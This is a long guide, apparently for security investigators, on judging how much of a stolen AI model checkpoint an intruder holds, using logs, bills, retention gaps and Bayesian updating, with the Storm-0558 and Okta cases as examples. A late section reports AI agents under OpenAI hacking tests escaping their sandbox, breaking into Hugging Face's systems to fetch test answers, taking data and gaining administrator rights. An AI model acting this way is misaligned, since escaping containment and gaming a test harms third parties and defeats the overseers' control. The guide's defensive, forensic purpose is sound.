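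*Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs* (2025) offers indirect evidence for this. Removing experts mainly harmed a model's ability to follow instructions, and a few worked examples or some fine-tuning restored much of the lost performance. However, those models had learned to follow instructions before the experts were removed, and a base model has not. A base model also lacks any reasoning training done after pretraining, which may have taken much of the developer's computing budget.

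The value of an older checkpoint depends partly on how much training it had received. One saved on day 95 of a 100-day run may be almost as useful as the final version, while one saved on day 10 is probably worth little. A complete older checkpoint runs as soon as the thief loads it, so a full copy of last year's model could easily be worth more than 78% of this year's. If the developer has since published the same model, even a perfect copy gives a thief nothing new.

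Optimizer state is the least valuable part of a checkpoint for its size. In the hypothetical 12 TB training checkpoint, the 32-bit weights take 4 TB and the optimizer state, Adam's two running averages, takes 8 TB. If the software saves them in separate files, an intruder could copy two-thirds of the bytes without getting any weights, or copy only the remaining third and have everything needed to run the model.

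The optimizer's running averages are useful only with the weights. A thief who has the weights but not the averages could start new averages and continue the training run, though less smoothly. Investigators should therefore calculate read coverage for the weights separately from read coverage for the whole training checkpoint.

### The cost of repair

Brown and colleagues repaired a small model that had originally trained on 7 trillion tokens. The repair took about 1 billion tokens, or 0.014% as many, and so cost roughly that fraction of the original training, because training cost for a model of a given size is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The same further training applied to random weights produced an MMLU score of 25.6%, about what guessing achieves on four-choice questions. The repaired model's ability therefore came from the copied weights, and the repair only made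 it usable again.

Suppose the invented model was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Repairing a copy by training it on 100 billion tokens would take about 0.5% of the original training compute, so a thief could fail ten times and still have used only 5%. That comparison excludes what the developer spent on research, data and unsuccessful runs.

An inexpensive repair may still fail. Brown and colleagues started with an approximate value for every weight, but a copy with missing shards has no values at all for some weights. The layer experiments show that some abilities may not return even after training on 94 billion tokens. None of the expert-removal studies tried to repair a model that had lost a large share of its experts at random, which is the case an investigator would most want to know about.

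### Is a partial copy far less valuable?

Brown and colleagues assume that a partial theft is worth far less than a complete one. The results for random gaps support this assumption, and so do the methods researchers use to repair pruned models, which rely on the complete model. Shrestha and colleagues used its answers, and Markovic-Voronov and colleagues adjusted the remaining experts to imitate its complete layers. A thief with a partial copy could not see the outputs of individual layers in the complete model, but might collect its answers from the developer's public service, which would give investigators another set of logs to check.

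A damaged copy would also add little as a working model if, even after repair, it performed worse than a model the thief could download for free, such as Kimi K3. The copy might still reveal the architecture or other trade secrets.

The opposing view is that investigators don't know whether the thief already has the missing part or could make up for it later. A log that shows someone reading 78% of a checkpoint doesn't rule out that someone took the other 22% from somewhere else. Files from identical copies fit together, and weights saved at different precisions can too, once converted. The thief can also keep the files and wait for a second break-in or better repair methods.

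Pruning methods are improving quickly. When cut to 48 of its 128 experts per layer, Qwen3-235B-A22B solved 41% of the LiveCodeBench problems if pruned with REAP and 56% if pruned with the newer method of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues. Both methods need the complete model, so a thief with a partial copy could not apply them directly, but the gain suggests that today's repair results may soon be outdated.

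Investigators can therefore reasonably assume that a partial copy is worth little if they can show that the missing parts stayed inside the network. The assumption is much weaker if their only evidence that those parts stayed there is a gap in the logs.

### When to treat a partial copy as a full theft

A developer that wrongly treats a partial copy as a full theft wastes money on its response. A developer that makes the opposite mistake may leave a working model in a stranger's hands without preparing for its use, and it can't take the copy back. This difference justifies a cautious rule. The developer should respond as if the whole model had gone if any of these conditions holds:

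- Unidentified data that could have left amounts to at least 1 bit per parameter, and investigators can't rule out that someone reduced the model first.
- The missing parts could have come from another copy whose reads and transfers the surviving records don't cover.
- The developer rebuilds the partial copy, spends up to 1% of the original training cost on repairing it, and finds that it beats the best freely available model at a task that matters.

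The 1-bit threshold is a judgement. The small model that Brown and colleagues tested still scored 48.4% on MMLU at 0.58 bits, so a figure below the threshold doesn't prove safety. The repair budget of 1% is about 70 times the share they used, to allow for a more determined thief. If the developer can't afford the test, it should assume that a copy with most of the weights would pass.

When none of the conditions holds, the developer can treat the theft as partial. It should then give extra protection to the shards the thief lacks and delete spare copies of them, because the thief needs those shards most.

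The invented example meets the first condition, since the unidentified 0.6 TB allows 4.8 bits per parameter. It probably meets the second as well. The 1.0 TB that left in the last 30 days was probably half of the 16-bit checkpoint, and the unidentified 0.6 TB could contain the other half of the weights, which take up only 0.5 TB in the 8-bit serving copy. Until someone identifies the 0.6 TB, the developer should respond as if the intruder had taken the whole model.

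## Missing logs and what silence in the logs shows

Investigators often search every log they have and find nothing suspicious. That may be because nobody stole the checkpoint, or because the theft happened where nobody was keeping logs. How strongly the lack of suspicious entries suggests that no theft occurred depends on how likely the surviving logs were to reveal one, which investigators can estimate.

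### Five ways a record goes missing

Many records never existed because nobody turned on logging, and they can't be created afterwards. Others were deleted when their retention period ended.

Logging systems can also drop records when they are busy. Google Cloud limits how much log data each project can write per minute and may reject anything above the limit. The default is 4.8 GB in some regions and 300 MB in the rest. Most customers stay well below that, but a proxy that sends its logs to Google Cloud could lose entries during its busiest hour.

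An intruder with administrator rights may turn logging off or delete stored logs. Turning off a log is an administrative change, and logs of administrative changes are harder to tamper with. AWS calls CloudTrail's Event history immutable, and customers can't delete Google Cloud's equivalent or shorten its retention. Investigators should search these records for changes to the logging settings before they treat a lack of suspicious log entries as evidence against theft.

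Another company may hold the missing record, such as the cloud provider, an internet carrier, or the host of a server that the intruder rented. That company may need a court order before it can hand anything over, and its logs keep expiring in the meantime.

A search can also come back empty even when the records exist. According to Google Cloud, the default view of its main log bucket leaves out data-access entries, so an investigator with only the ordinary Logs Viewer role will not see them. CloudTrail's Event history covers one region at a time, so a search misses activity in all other regions. If an investigator loads old entries from a backup into a Google log bucket with 30-day retention, Google accepts the entries but does not store any older than 30 days.

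### Storm-0558, 2023

Several of these problems affected a single investigation. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a group that Microsoft then called Storm-0558, and now calls Antique Typhoon, read email at 22 organisations in May and June 2023. The Board, a US panel of officials and private-sector experts, reports that multiple sources link the group to China.

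The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. It used the key to forge tokens, the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the forged tokens open business and government mailboxes too.

The MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to mailboxes, revealed the intrusion. The US State Department had this log because it paid for a premium licence. Its security staff had also written a rule, known as Big Yellow Taxi, that raised an alert when applications used mailboxes in unusual ways. State noticed odd activity on 15 June, and the alerts followed the next day. The rule had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from State alone.

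Few if any other victims had bought that log. On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was a victim and turned on the premium logging, but it couldn't supply earlier premium logs because it had never collected them. Microsoft at first dated the access to Commerce's data to 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access on 6 June. British victims lacked the premium log too, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

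The start date is also uncertain. Microsoft gave it as 15 May, 31 days before the State Department noticed anything, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, since logs were normally kept for only 30 days. When the earliest trace of an intruder is about as old as the log itself, it may only mark where the surviving records begin.

Nobody has found any record of the theft of the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses and published the one it considered most probable on 6 September 2023, in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*. According to this account, a signing system crashed in April 2021, and a software fault left the key in the crash dump, a snapshot of the crashed program. The dump was later moved to a less protected network, where the group could reach it through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that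 it had no logs of the theft because of its retention policies.

Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 that the account was inaccurate, but corrected the public version only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. In the correction, Microsoft's "leading hypothesis" is still that the key left the secure environment through operational errors and that the group reached it through the engineer's account. The Board concluded that Microsoft does not know how or when the group got the key.

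Microsoft no longer had logs that could contradict the crash-dump story, and it published a plausible sequence of events as if it were a finding. A developer could easily do the same after a checkpoint is stolen. The Board recommended that cloud providers keep logs of access to a signing key while the key is in use and for at least two years afterward, and keep some valuable logs for ten years or more. By the same reasoning, a developer should keep a checkpoint's read logs for as long as the checkpoint is worth stealing.

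### Default retention and how long intruders stay

The defaults below come mostly from AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, AWS (2023) and Google Cloud.

| Log | On by default | Default retention |
|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail Event history (administrative changes) | Yes | 90 days |
| AWS data events and flow logs | No | Until the customer deletes them |
| AWS CloudTrail Lake (a searchable event store) | No | 1 year, extendable to 10 |
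| Google Cloud Admin Activity logs | Yes | 400 days, fixed |
| Google Cloud data-access logs | No | 30 days, adjustable from 1 to 3,650 |
| Google Cloud VPC Flow Logs | No | 30 days, adjustable from 1 to 3,650 |
| Azure activity log (administrative changes) | Yes | 90 days |
| Azure Storage resource logs | No | Depends on where the customer sends them |

Google Cloud's default retention period is 13 times as long for records of who changed a setting as for records of who read a file. AWS closed CloudTrail Lake to new customers on 31 May 2026, so a developer that isn't already using it needs another way to store searchable logs.

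Whether these periods are long enough depends on dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before the victim finds out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports dwell times from the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. The global median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, malware that hides on network devices, lasted nearly 400 days.

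People who steal model weights probably resemble spies more than ordinary criminals, who often want to be noticed so that they can demand a ransom. In half of the espionage cases, logs kept for 30 days would have lost at least the first 92 days of the intrusion by the time the victim noticed it, and logs kept for 90 days would have lost at least the first 32. Kutscher warns that victims who keep logs for only 90 days may be unable to see how the intruder got in, and advises keeping logs for much longer.

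These dwell times may underestimate how long intruders typically go unnoticed, because they include only intrusions that somebody discovered and asked Mandiant to investigate. Old log entries also keep expiring after the discovery. If a developer notices an intruder after 14 days but takes another 20 to suspend deletion, a 30-day log will no longer cover the first four days of the intrusion. Suspending deletion should therefore be one of the first steps in any response.

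### The US federal logging rule

In August 2021 the White House budget office (OMB) told federal agencies, in memorandum M-21-31, to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage. Security companies often cited the memorandum as a benchmark. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) rescinded it on 22 May 2026, on the grounds that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

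The new memorandum, M-26-14, requires logs to be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14* reports that this cuts required retention by roughly 60%, which matches a fall from 30 months to 12. A year of logs covers the median espionage case but not the longest BRICKSTORM intrusions.

The memorandum is inconsistent about how many months of logs must be searchable. Its baseline requires six months, but its maturity scale requires only three at level 3 and doesn't require six until level 4. Agencies must reach level 3 within 320 days after CISA publishes a detailed logging guide. CISA had until 20 August 2026 to publish the guide, and if it met that date, agencies have until early July 2027.

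AI developers don't have to follow M-26-14 for their own systems, but two of its requirements are useful to them. Agencies must collect logs that identify which objects someone accessed and logs that help determine how much data was affected. The memorandum measures coverage as well as retention. At level 3, an agency needs logs for at least 90% of the machines and software in its inventory, so up to 10% may have none.

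### Mapping routes against days

A coverage map is a table with a row for each route the checkpoint could have taken out and a column for each period covered by the same set of surviving records. In each cell, the investigator writes which records exist and how likely they were to reveal a theft by that route in that period. Gaps are easier to notice in this table than in a list of logs, which usually includes only the logs that exist.

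In a variant of the invented example, the exposure window is still 45 days and the same records survive, but investigators find no odd reads, no unattributed egress and no excess on the bill. The account the intruder stole belonged to the team that runs the inference region, so investigators judge that a thief would most likely have used the copy there.

| Route (invented variant) | Chance that a thief would use it | Days 1–15 | Days 16–45 | Detection chance, all 45 days |
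|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the training bucket | 20% | 90% (read logs) | 90% (read logs) | 90% |
| Copying from a test machine's disk to the internet | 15% | 80% (bill) | 95% (bill and flow records) | 90% |
| Sharing a disk snapshot | 5% | 90% (administrative log) | 90% (administrative log) | 90% |
| Reading the inference region's bucket | 60% | 0% (no useful records) | 10% (flow records mixed with customer traffic) | 7% |

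The last column assumes that a theft was equally likely on any day, so days 16–45 count twice as much as days 1–15. The overall detection chance is

d = Σ w<sub>i</sub> d<sub>i</sub>

where w<sub>i</sub> is the chance that a thief would use route i and d<sub>i</sub> is the detection chance for that route. Here it comes to 40%, even though three of the four routes are at 90%.

The map also shows that the most important gap is the lack of data-access logs in the inference region. Turning them on would have raised the total to 90%, if they had worked as well as the training bucket's logs. Keeping flow records for all 45 days would have raised it only to about 43%.

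### Updating the probability of theft

Before searching the logs, the investigators put the probability of a theft at 20%. This is the prior. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a search that finds nothing:

P(theft | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p))

Here p is the prior probability of theft, and d is the probability that the search would detect a theft if one happened. The numerator is the probability that a theft happened and the search missed it. The denominator adds the probability that no theft happened.

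Out of 1,000 break-ins like this one, 200 would involve a theft and 800 would not. With a 90% chance of detecting a theft, the search would find 180 of the thefts and miss 20. It would find nothing in 820 cases, and 20 of those, or about 2%, would be thefts. With a 40% chance, it would miss 120 thefts and find nothing in 920 cases, so about 13% of those cases would be thefts.

One setting in the inference region therefore accounts for the difference between 13% and 2%. About 12 of the remaining 13 percentage points come from the inference region, so further work should concentrate there.

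| Prior | Detection chance 0% | 40% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 20% | 13% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 9% | 1% |

If the records could not have revealed a theft, finding no sign of one should not change the estimate that a theft occurred. When a search is likely to detect a theft, the effect of finding nothing depends mainly on the chance of a miss. Raising the detection chance from 90% to 99% therefore matters about as much as raising it from zero to 90%, because each cuts the chance of a miss by a factor of ten.

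The formula assumes that investigators never find anything suspicious when there was no theft. If one in ten cases without a theft produced a false lead they couldn't explain, silence would be slightly weaker evidence against theft. The 2.4% would rise to 2.7% and the 13% to 14%.

### Where the two numbers come from

No published statistics give the share of intruders with access to model weights who go on to copy them, so the prior is a judgement. It should reflect what the intruder could reach, how long they were inside, whether they seemed to be looking for models, and who they probably were. Reasonable people may disagree severalfold, so it is better to calculate the result for both a low and a high prior. If a theft had a 40% chance of being detected and none was, priors of 5% and 50% fall to 3% and 38%, and the developer may have to prepare for the higher result.

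The prior must not include the result of the log search. An analyst who says "probably 5%, since nobody has seen anything in the logs" and then applies Bayes' rule to the same logs has counted the lack of log evidence twice.

Investigators can detect a theft from the logs only if a record of it was created, the record survived, and they find and recognise it. If the chances of these three steps are 98%, 97% and 95%, each assuming the previous step succeeded, the chance of detection is about 90%. People tend to overestimate the chance that investigators will find and recognise the record. Okta's investigators, for instance, spent two weeks searching for the wrong type of event.

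Investigators can test how likely they are to detect a theft by copying a checkpoint-sized dummy file along each route and asking a colleague who doesn't know the details to find the transfer in the logs. Similarly, after the Storm-0558 intrusion, CISA imitated the group's method of downloading email and concluded that the group couldn't have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed records. Anyone with that log could therefore detect a similar intrusion.

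A few successful tests prove less than they seem to. If a search finds all n test copies, the detection chance is at least

0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

with 95% confidence. Ten successes out of ten support only 74%, and it takes 29 in a row to support 90%. The tests also measure today's settings, so investigators need the configuration history to show that the logs worked the same way during the exposure window.

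### Gaps with a common cause

If two logs each have an 80% chance of revealing a theft and they fail independently, both miss it 4% of the time, and silence in both reduces a 20% prior probability of theft to about 1%.

But logs often fail together. Suppose both logs go to one storage account, and in 15% of thefts the intruder is able to wipe it. Each log still misses 20% of thefts, but 15.3% of thefts now appear in neither. The chance of detecting a theft falls from 96% to 85%, and the probability of theft after a search that finds nothing nearly quadruples, to 3.7%. Before multiplying miss rates, investigators should ask whether one administrator account, expiry rule or collector could have disabled several logs at once.

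An intruder who had seen the logging settings might choose the inference region because of its logging gaps. That would raise the region's share above 60% and lower the overall chance of detection. Signs that the intruder viewed those settings should therefore make investigators less reassured by a lack of suspicious log entries elsewhere.

An unexplained gap in the logs can even be evidence of theft. Logs that expired on schedule would be missing whether or not there was a theft, so their absence doesn't change its probability. But suppose a read log stopped without explanation for six hours during the exposure window, and that such a stop would occur in 2% of cases without a theft and 20% of cases with one. The stop would multiply the odds of theft by ten, from 1:4 to 10:4, raising the probability from 20% to 71%. These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but investigators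 should explain a stop like that before they treat a lack of suspicious log entries as reassuring.

### "No evidence" and evidence that nothing happened

A company has evidence that no theft happened only if it has records that would probably have shown one and has searched them properly. After a break-in, companies often announce that they found no evidence of data theft, but a company with no logs could truthfully announce the same thing.

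Microsoft found no evidence that a malicious insider took part in the Storm-0558 intrusion, and it considers insider involvement unlikely. It may well be right, but it lacks logs of how the key was stolen, so outsiders can't judge how strongly this finding counts against an insider without knowing which records Microsoft's investigators checked.

A physical limit, such as the top speed of a machine's only connection, is stronger evidence than a log with no apparent signs of theft, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a suspicious entry. In the variant, the developer has good evidence that nobody read the checkpoint from the training bucket, but almost no such evidence for the inference region. A single announcement covering both would hide this difference.

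## Combining the evidence into a stated finding

In the invented break-in, the investigators now have several byte counts that measure different things over different periods. The company's directors want to know what the intruder has. The investigators can list the possible explanations, work out the least and the most data that could have left by each route, check which sources could be wrong at the same time, and grade each claim separately.

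### Listing rival explanations

The storage logs show that the intruder's account read 1.56 TB of distinct shards. The routers recorded 1.07 TB of unattributed egress over 30 days, and the cloud bill shows 1.6 TB more than normal over 45 days. The router and billing figures agree if the data left at an even rate, since 1.6 TB over 45 days is 35.6 GB a day, or 1.07 TB over 30 days. The billing figure is also close to the 1.56 TB that the account read. All three totals are therefore consistent with the intruder reading 312 shards and sending them out evenly over the whole exposure window.

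The dates contradict that explanation, because 0.6 TB left before the account's first logged read on day 16. Investigators should therefore list the alternatives, and what they would expect to see under each, before they settle on one.

| Explanation (invented example) | What investigators should find if it is true | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, only an engineer's test and a forgotten service | Somebody recognises the job and the destination | Nobody recognises either |
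| Theft of part of one copy | Unexplained traffic starts after the packing on day 20 | It does, but another 0.6 TB left before day 16 |
| Theft from two copies | Model files leave before day 16 | 0.6 TB left, contents unknown |
| Theft of a complete copy from the inference region | Possibly nothing in the training network's records | No records that could settle it |

The even transfer would have added about 178 GB of unexplained traffic on days 16 to 20, but the surviving flow records in the example show almost none. From day 21 to day 45, they show about 40 GB of file data a day going to a rented server at a hosting company where the developer has no account. The total is 1.00 TB, and the daily amount matches the archive parts that someone deleted from the staging machine. The records come from the outer side of a NAT gateway, so they give the destination but not the machine that sent the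 data.

The bill is also consistent with a pace of 40 GB a day and a five-day pause. At that pace, 15 days of transfers total 0.6 TB and 25 days total 1.0 TB, which match the bill for the two periods. But given the margin of error on the 0.6 TB figure, the earlier pace could have been anywhere from 33 to 47 GB a day, so the match is only weak evidence that the intruder also sent the earlier 0.6 TB.

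### A minimum and a maximum for each route

The confirmed minimum is the amount of checkpoint data that must have left, given the records. The maximum not excluded is the largest amount that no record or physical limit rules out. If several sources cover the same route and period, the investigator takes the tightest limits:

minimum = max(L<sub>1</sub>, …, L<sub>n</sub>)

maximum = min(U<sub>1</sub>, …, U<sub>n</sub>)

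Here L<sub>i</sub> and U<sub>i</sub> are the lower and upper limits from source i. If the minimum is larger than the maximum, at least one source is wrong or measures a different quantity. For example, the 1.56 TB read doesn't conflict with the routers' limit of 1.02 TB, because the routers' limit applies to egress, not reads.

Maximums for different routes or periods can be added. Adding minimums can overstate how much of the checkpoint the intruder has, because they may have taken the same shard twice.

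| Route and period (invented example) | Confirmed minimum | Best estimate | Maximum not excluded | What sets the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training network to the internet, days 1–15 | 0 | Unknown | 0.7 TB | Cloud bill |
| Training network to the internet, days 16–45 | 0 | 1.00 TB | 1.02 TB | Router counters |
| Inference region to the internet, days 1–45 | 0 | Unknown | 2 TB | Only the size of the checkpoint |

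A full table would also have rows for disk snapshots, drives and copies inside the cloud.

All the minimums are zero because nobody has opened the password-protected archive parts, tied the traffic to the staging machine or found a copy outside the developer's systems. The developer could truthfully announce that it has not confirmed any theft of weights, even though its best estimate is that half of the checkpoint was stolen. Giving only the minimum would mislead readers, so the finding should also include the best estimate and the maximum.

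Adding the maximums for the training network gives 1.72 TB, or 86% of the 16-bit checkpoint. This is slightly below the 90% limit from the bill alone because each period uses its best source. For metered internet traffic from the training network, the bill therefore rules out a complete, uncompressed copy of the 16-bit checkpoint or the 12 TB training checkpoint, but not the serving copy or a version at lower precision. The bill can't set a maximum for theft from the inference region, where customer traffic would hide 2 TB.

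### The 88 unread shards

The account didn't read 88 of the 400 shards from the training bucket, but the intruder could have copied them from the inference region, which holds the same 400 shards and where nobody logged reads. The 88 shards take up 0.44 TB, so they would fit in the 0.6 TB that left during the first 15 days. An intruder who already had them would have had no reason to read them again from the training bucket.

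Lack of disk space is a simpler explanation. The staging machine had 3.6 TB free, and the intruder's packing method needed room for both the originals and the archive, so it could handle at most 1.8 TB, or 360 shards, in one batch. But after the packing, the machine still had about 2 TB free, more than enough for the remaining 88 shards, and the intruder kept access for another 25 days without reading them. The intruder may have been in no hurry, because sending the first 312 shards at 40 GB a day would have taken 39 days.

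The positions of the unread shards in the file list could help. If they are the last 88, the intruder probably stopped partway through. If they are the first 88, the intruder may have been continuing a copy they had started elsewhere.

An intruder who took those 88 shards from the second copy would probably still have only 288 of the 400 outside, because 112 of the shards the account read were still on the staging machine. Completing the set at 16 bits would mean taking 200 shards, or 1.0 TB, from the unlogged copy. The training network could not have sent that much in the first 15 days, so at least some of those shards would have had to leave through the inference region's own connection. But at 8 bits, the same weights would have fitted in the 0.6 TB.

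### Checking whether sources are independent

Two sources that agree count as two pieces of evidence only if the same mistake is unlikely to affect both. The router total and the bill only partly meet this condition, because both depend on the known services' own logs. If one of those services sent 10 GB a day more than it logged throughout the last 30 days, both remainders for that period would be 0.3 TB too high, and they would still agree.

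The storage logs and the disk-use history match on all four nights, and they are less dependent on each other because separate systems wrote them. The flow records and the deleted archive parts also come from separate systems, and their daily amounts match for 25 days. Investigators should still check whether one administrator account could have altered all of these records.

Two analysts who discuss a case before estimating a probability will tend to give similar answers, and can make the same mistake. It is better for each to write down an estimate before they talk, and for the report to give the range if they still disagree afterwards.

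### Grading the claims and writing the finding

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) uses four labels for claims about a break-in: confirmed, assessed, unknown and corrected. "Assessed" means that a named source has interpreted the evidence and says what that evidence is. The labels separate facts from interpretation, but an assessed claim could be anything from a guess to a near certainty. Adding a probability tells the reader where in that range the claim falls.

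The finding for the invented example takes three sentences:

> Between days 16 and 19, the intruder read 78% of the 16-bit checkpoint, or 312 of its 400 shards (confirmed). Between days 21 and 45, the intruder sent about 200 of those shards, half of the checkpoint, to a server outside the company (assessed, at least 95% likely). The intruder may also have enough of the remaining weights to run the model, because 0.6 TB of unidentified data left the company earlier and nobody logged reads of the second copy (unresolved, 25% to 60% likely).

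The first sentence is confirmed because the storage logs record complete reads and the disk history matches them. The evaluation team has also established that none of its members ran the job, and an ordinary test would not have left password-protected archives. The second sentence is a strong inference from matching amounts and dates. The percentages in the third are judgements by two analysts, one of whom thought the 0.6 TB was probably ordinary company data.

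Each sentence concerns a different claim, so new evidence can change one without affecting the others.

| New fact (invented example) | How the finding changes |
|---|---|
| The rented server holds archive parts 1 to 50, and their contents match the checkpoint | The second sentence becomes confirmed |
| The hosting company's records show that the server also received 0.6 TB in the first 15 days | The third rises to perhaps 50–80%, because the same intruder probably sent both |
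| An engineer identifies the 0.6 TB as a dataset sent to a partner | The third falls to perhaps 5–20%, and only the inference region still matters |
| The inference region's bucket sent 2 TB more than its server starts explain | The third rises above 70% |
| Investigators open the 28 surviving parts and find something other than the model | The first stands, but the second no longer has good support |

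Most of these facts would change the third sentence, so further work would help most there. But the developer should already be responding as if the whole model had been stolen.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI concluded that the models were trying to get the test answers. Investigators at OpenAI, where the intrusion began, and at Hugging Face, its target, had to work out what had been taken. Both companies published findings while that work continued.

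*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of its technical timeline. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the AI agents (models working through software tools) and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. They matched the agents' own logs from an outside machine with Hugging Face's records, but investigators of a theft rarely have the intruder's logs.

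The number of actions is a poor guide to how much data was taken. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face said most of the actions failed. Daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613 actions, including 4,914 on 9 and 10 July. Dubach dates the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July, so more than a quarter of the actions came before it. The total is also a minimum, because it includes only the actions that investigators could recover, and they deciphered most but not all of the agents' encrypted material.

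OpenAI and Hugging Face began by investigating separately. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes an alert on 19 July that at first seemed unrelated to the break-in Hugging Face had announced three days earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account at an outside storage service. It asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

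Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server. The account alone would have been weaker evidence, because its login details had been publicly exposed and an unrelated intruder could have used them. The hostname pointed to OpenAI specifically. The match was convincing partly because each company had collected its evidence before comparing it with the other's.

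OpenAI's report gives exact sizes for some of the data that left. The agents downloaded a 16 MB archive of private test material, split it into five encrypted parts and put them in a public dataset on Hugging Face. They also downloaded a 731 MB private file twice, first to an outside machine and later to OpenAI's environment. Counting both downloads would give 1,462 MB, but the agents obtained only 731 MB of distinct data from them. Together, the archive and the file come to 747 MB, less than a sixth of one 5 GB shard in the invented example.

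Those 747 MB are a minimum for the whole incident. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories, whose sizes the report doesn't give. Its entry for 13 July describes a "large-scale exfiltration" from Hugging Face's cloud environment, again without a byte count. Readers can't calculate a maximum from the report.

According to Dubach, Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its databases by the nodes (machines) it examined, but Dubach notes that data could still have left the environment. OpenAI counted 41 Hugging Face production workers on which the agents had run code, so the strength of the finding depends on how many of the affected machines Hugging Face examined and what their logs would have recorded.

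None of the accounts cited here reports a theft of model weights. Hugging Face identified five datasets as the only customer content that the agents accessed. OpenAI's report mentions weights only when it describes securing them after the incident, and it doesn't include a finding that no weights left. Whether any did is a fair question, because on 19 July agents also gained administrator rights in part of OpenAI's own research environment.

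OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of research models and locked down their weights. It then found another checkpoint from the family, which had been receiving little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Even a developer actively looking for its own checkpoints had missed one for six days. OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations.

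### How the public accounts changed

Hugging Face corrected several details after it published its timeline on 27 July. It clarified that the recovered activity lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside its systems for only about two and a half. It also softened its description of the five datasets. Their names and files suggested a connection to the test, but Hugging Face had not verified that every file was an answer key. On 30 July, it corrected its account of who had set up the outside machine the agents used. Dubach argues that dated corrections like these are better than silent changes because readers can see what each company knew and when.

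The start of the exposure window also became less certain. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) cites researchers who found that OpenAI's agents had taken over user accounts and probed the site as early as May. In its August report, OpenAI had described similar activity on 26 May but said there was no evidence linking it to the July break-in. If the May activity and the break-in are connected, the window begins about six weeks earlier. By 20 July, when the companies compared their evidence, a log kept for 30 days would no longer have covered the first 25 days of that longer window.

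Redwood Research's outside review focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. Its findings therefore provide little evidence about whether the intrusion began in May or what happened to OpenAI's own files on 19 July.

### Stating a range early or waiting for certainty

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was published on 16 July, three days after the company cut off the agents. It confirmed access to some internal datasets and credentials, and said the company was still assessing whether customer or partner data was affected. The later timeline answered that question by listing five customer datasets, which did not contradict the first notice. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders. It published its full technical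 report 36 days later.

The case for waiting is that early statements are often wrong and people remember them. OpenAI first said that the models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. In its corrected account, Hugging Face said only that the files appeared to be connected to the test. Okta had to revise its early figure from less than 1% of customers to nearly all of them. A company that keeps revising its account may lose its customers' trust, and an early announcement can also show an intruder what investigators have found.

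Other people may need to act before the investigation is complete. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, advice that would have been much less useful six weeks later. Outside companies may hold records that will soon expire, and they need to be asked to preserve them. Some questions are also never answered with certainty. Microsoft still doesn't know how intruders obtained its signing key.

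Most of the reasons to wait apply to publishing a single figure or a confident account of what happened. A company can publish a range earlier if it is wide enough. "At least 134 customers, and possibly all of them" would have remained true throughout Okta's investigation. As evidence accumulates, the minimum should rise and the maximum should fall, so each new range lies inside the previous one. If it doesn't, one of the earlier limits was wrong and the company should explain why.

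Reporting a range also has drawbacks. "Possibly the whole model" may alarm customers over a theft that never happened, and the company's managers may press investigators to publish only the confirmed minimum. Publishing only the minimum can cause trouble later. California has since sued OpenAI, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report citing NBC News. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but made only 27 cases public.

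A published range also depends on assumptions that may be wrong. In the invented example, the limit of 1.72 TB for the training network assumes that the intruder arrived no earlier than day 1 and used metered internet traffic. If investigators find that the intruder entered earlier, as the researchers cited by CNA suggested in the Hugging Face case, they must recalculate the limit. The finding should therefore state the dates and routes it covers.

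A short delay is reasonable if a specific check could change what people need to do. The invented developer might wait a day to compare the inference bucket's traffic with its server starts, because that could substantially change the third sentence. Getting the contents of the rented server may require a court order and take months. The developer should publish its range before then, because the intruder may already be able to run the model.
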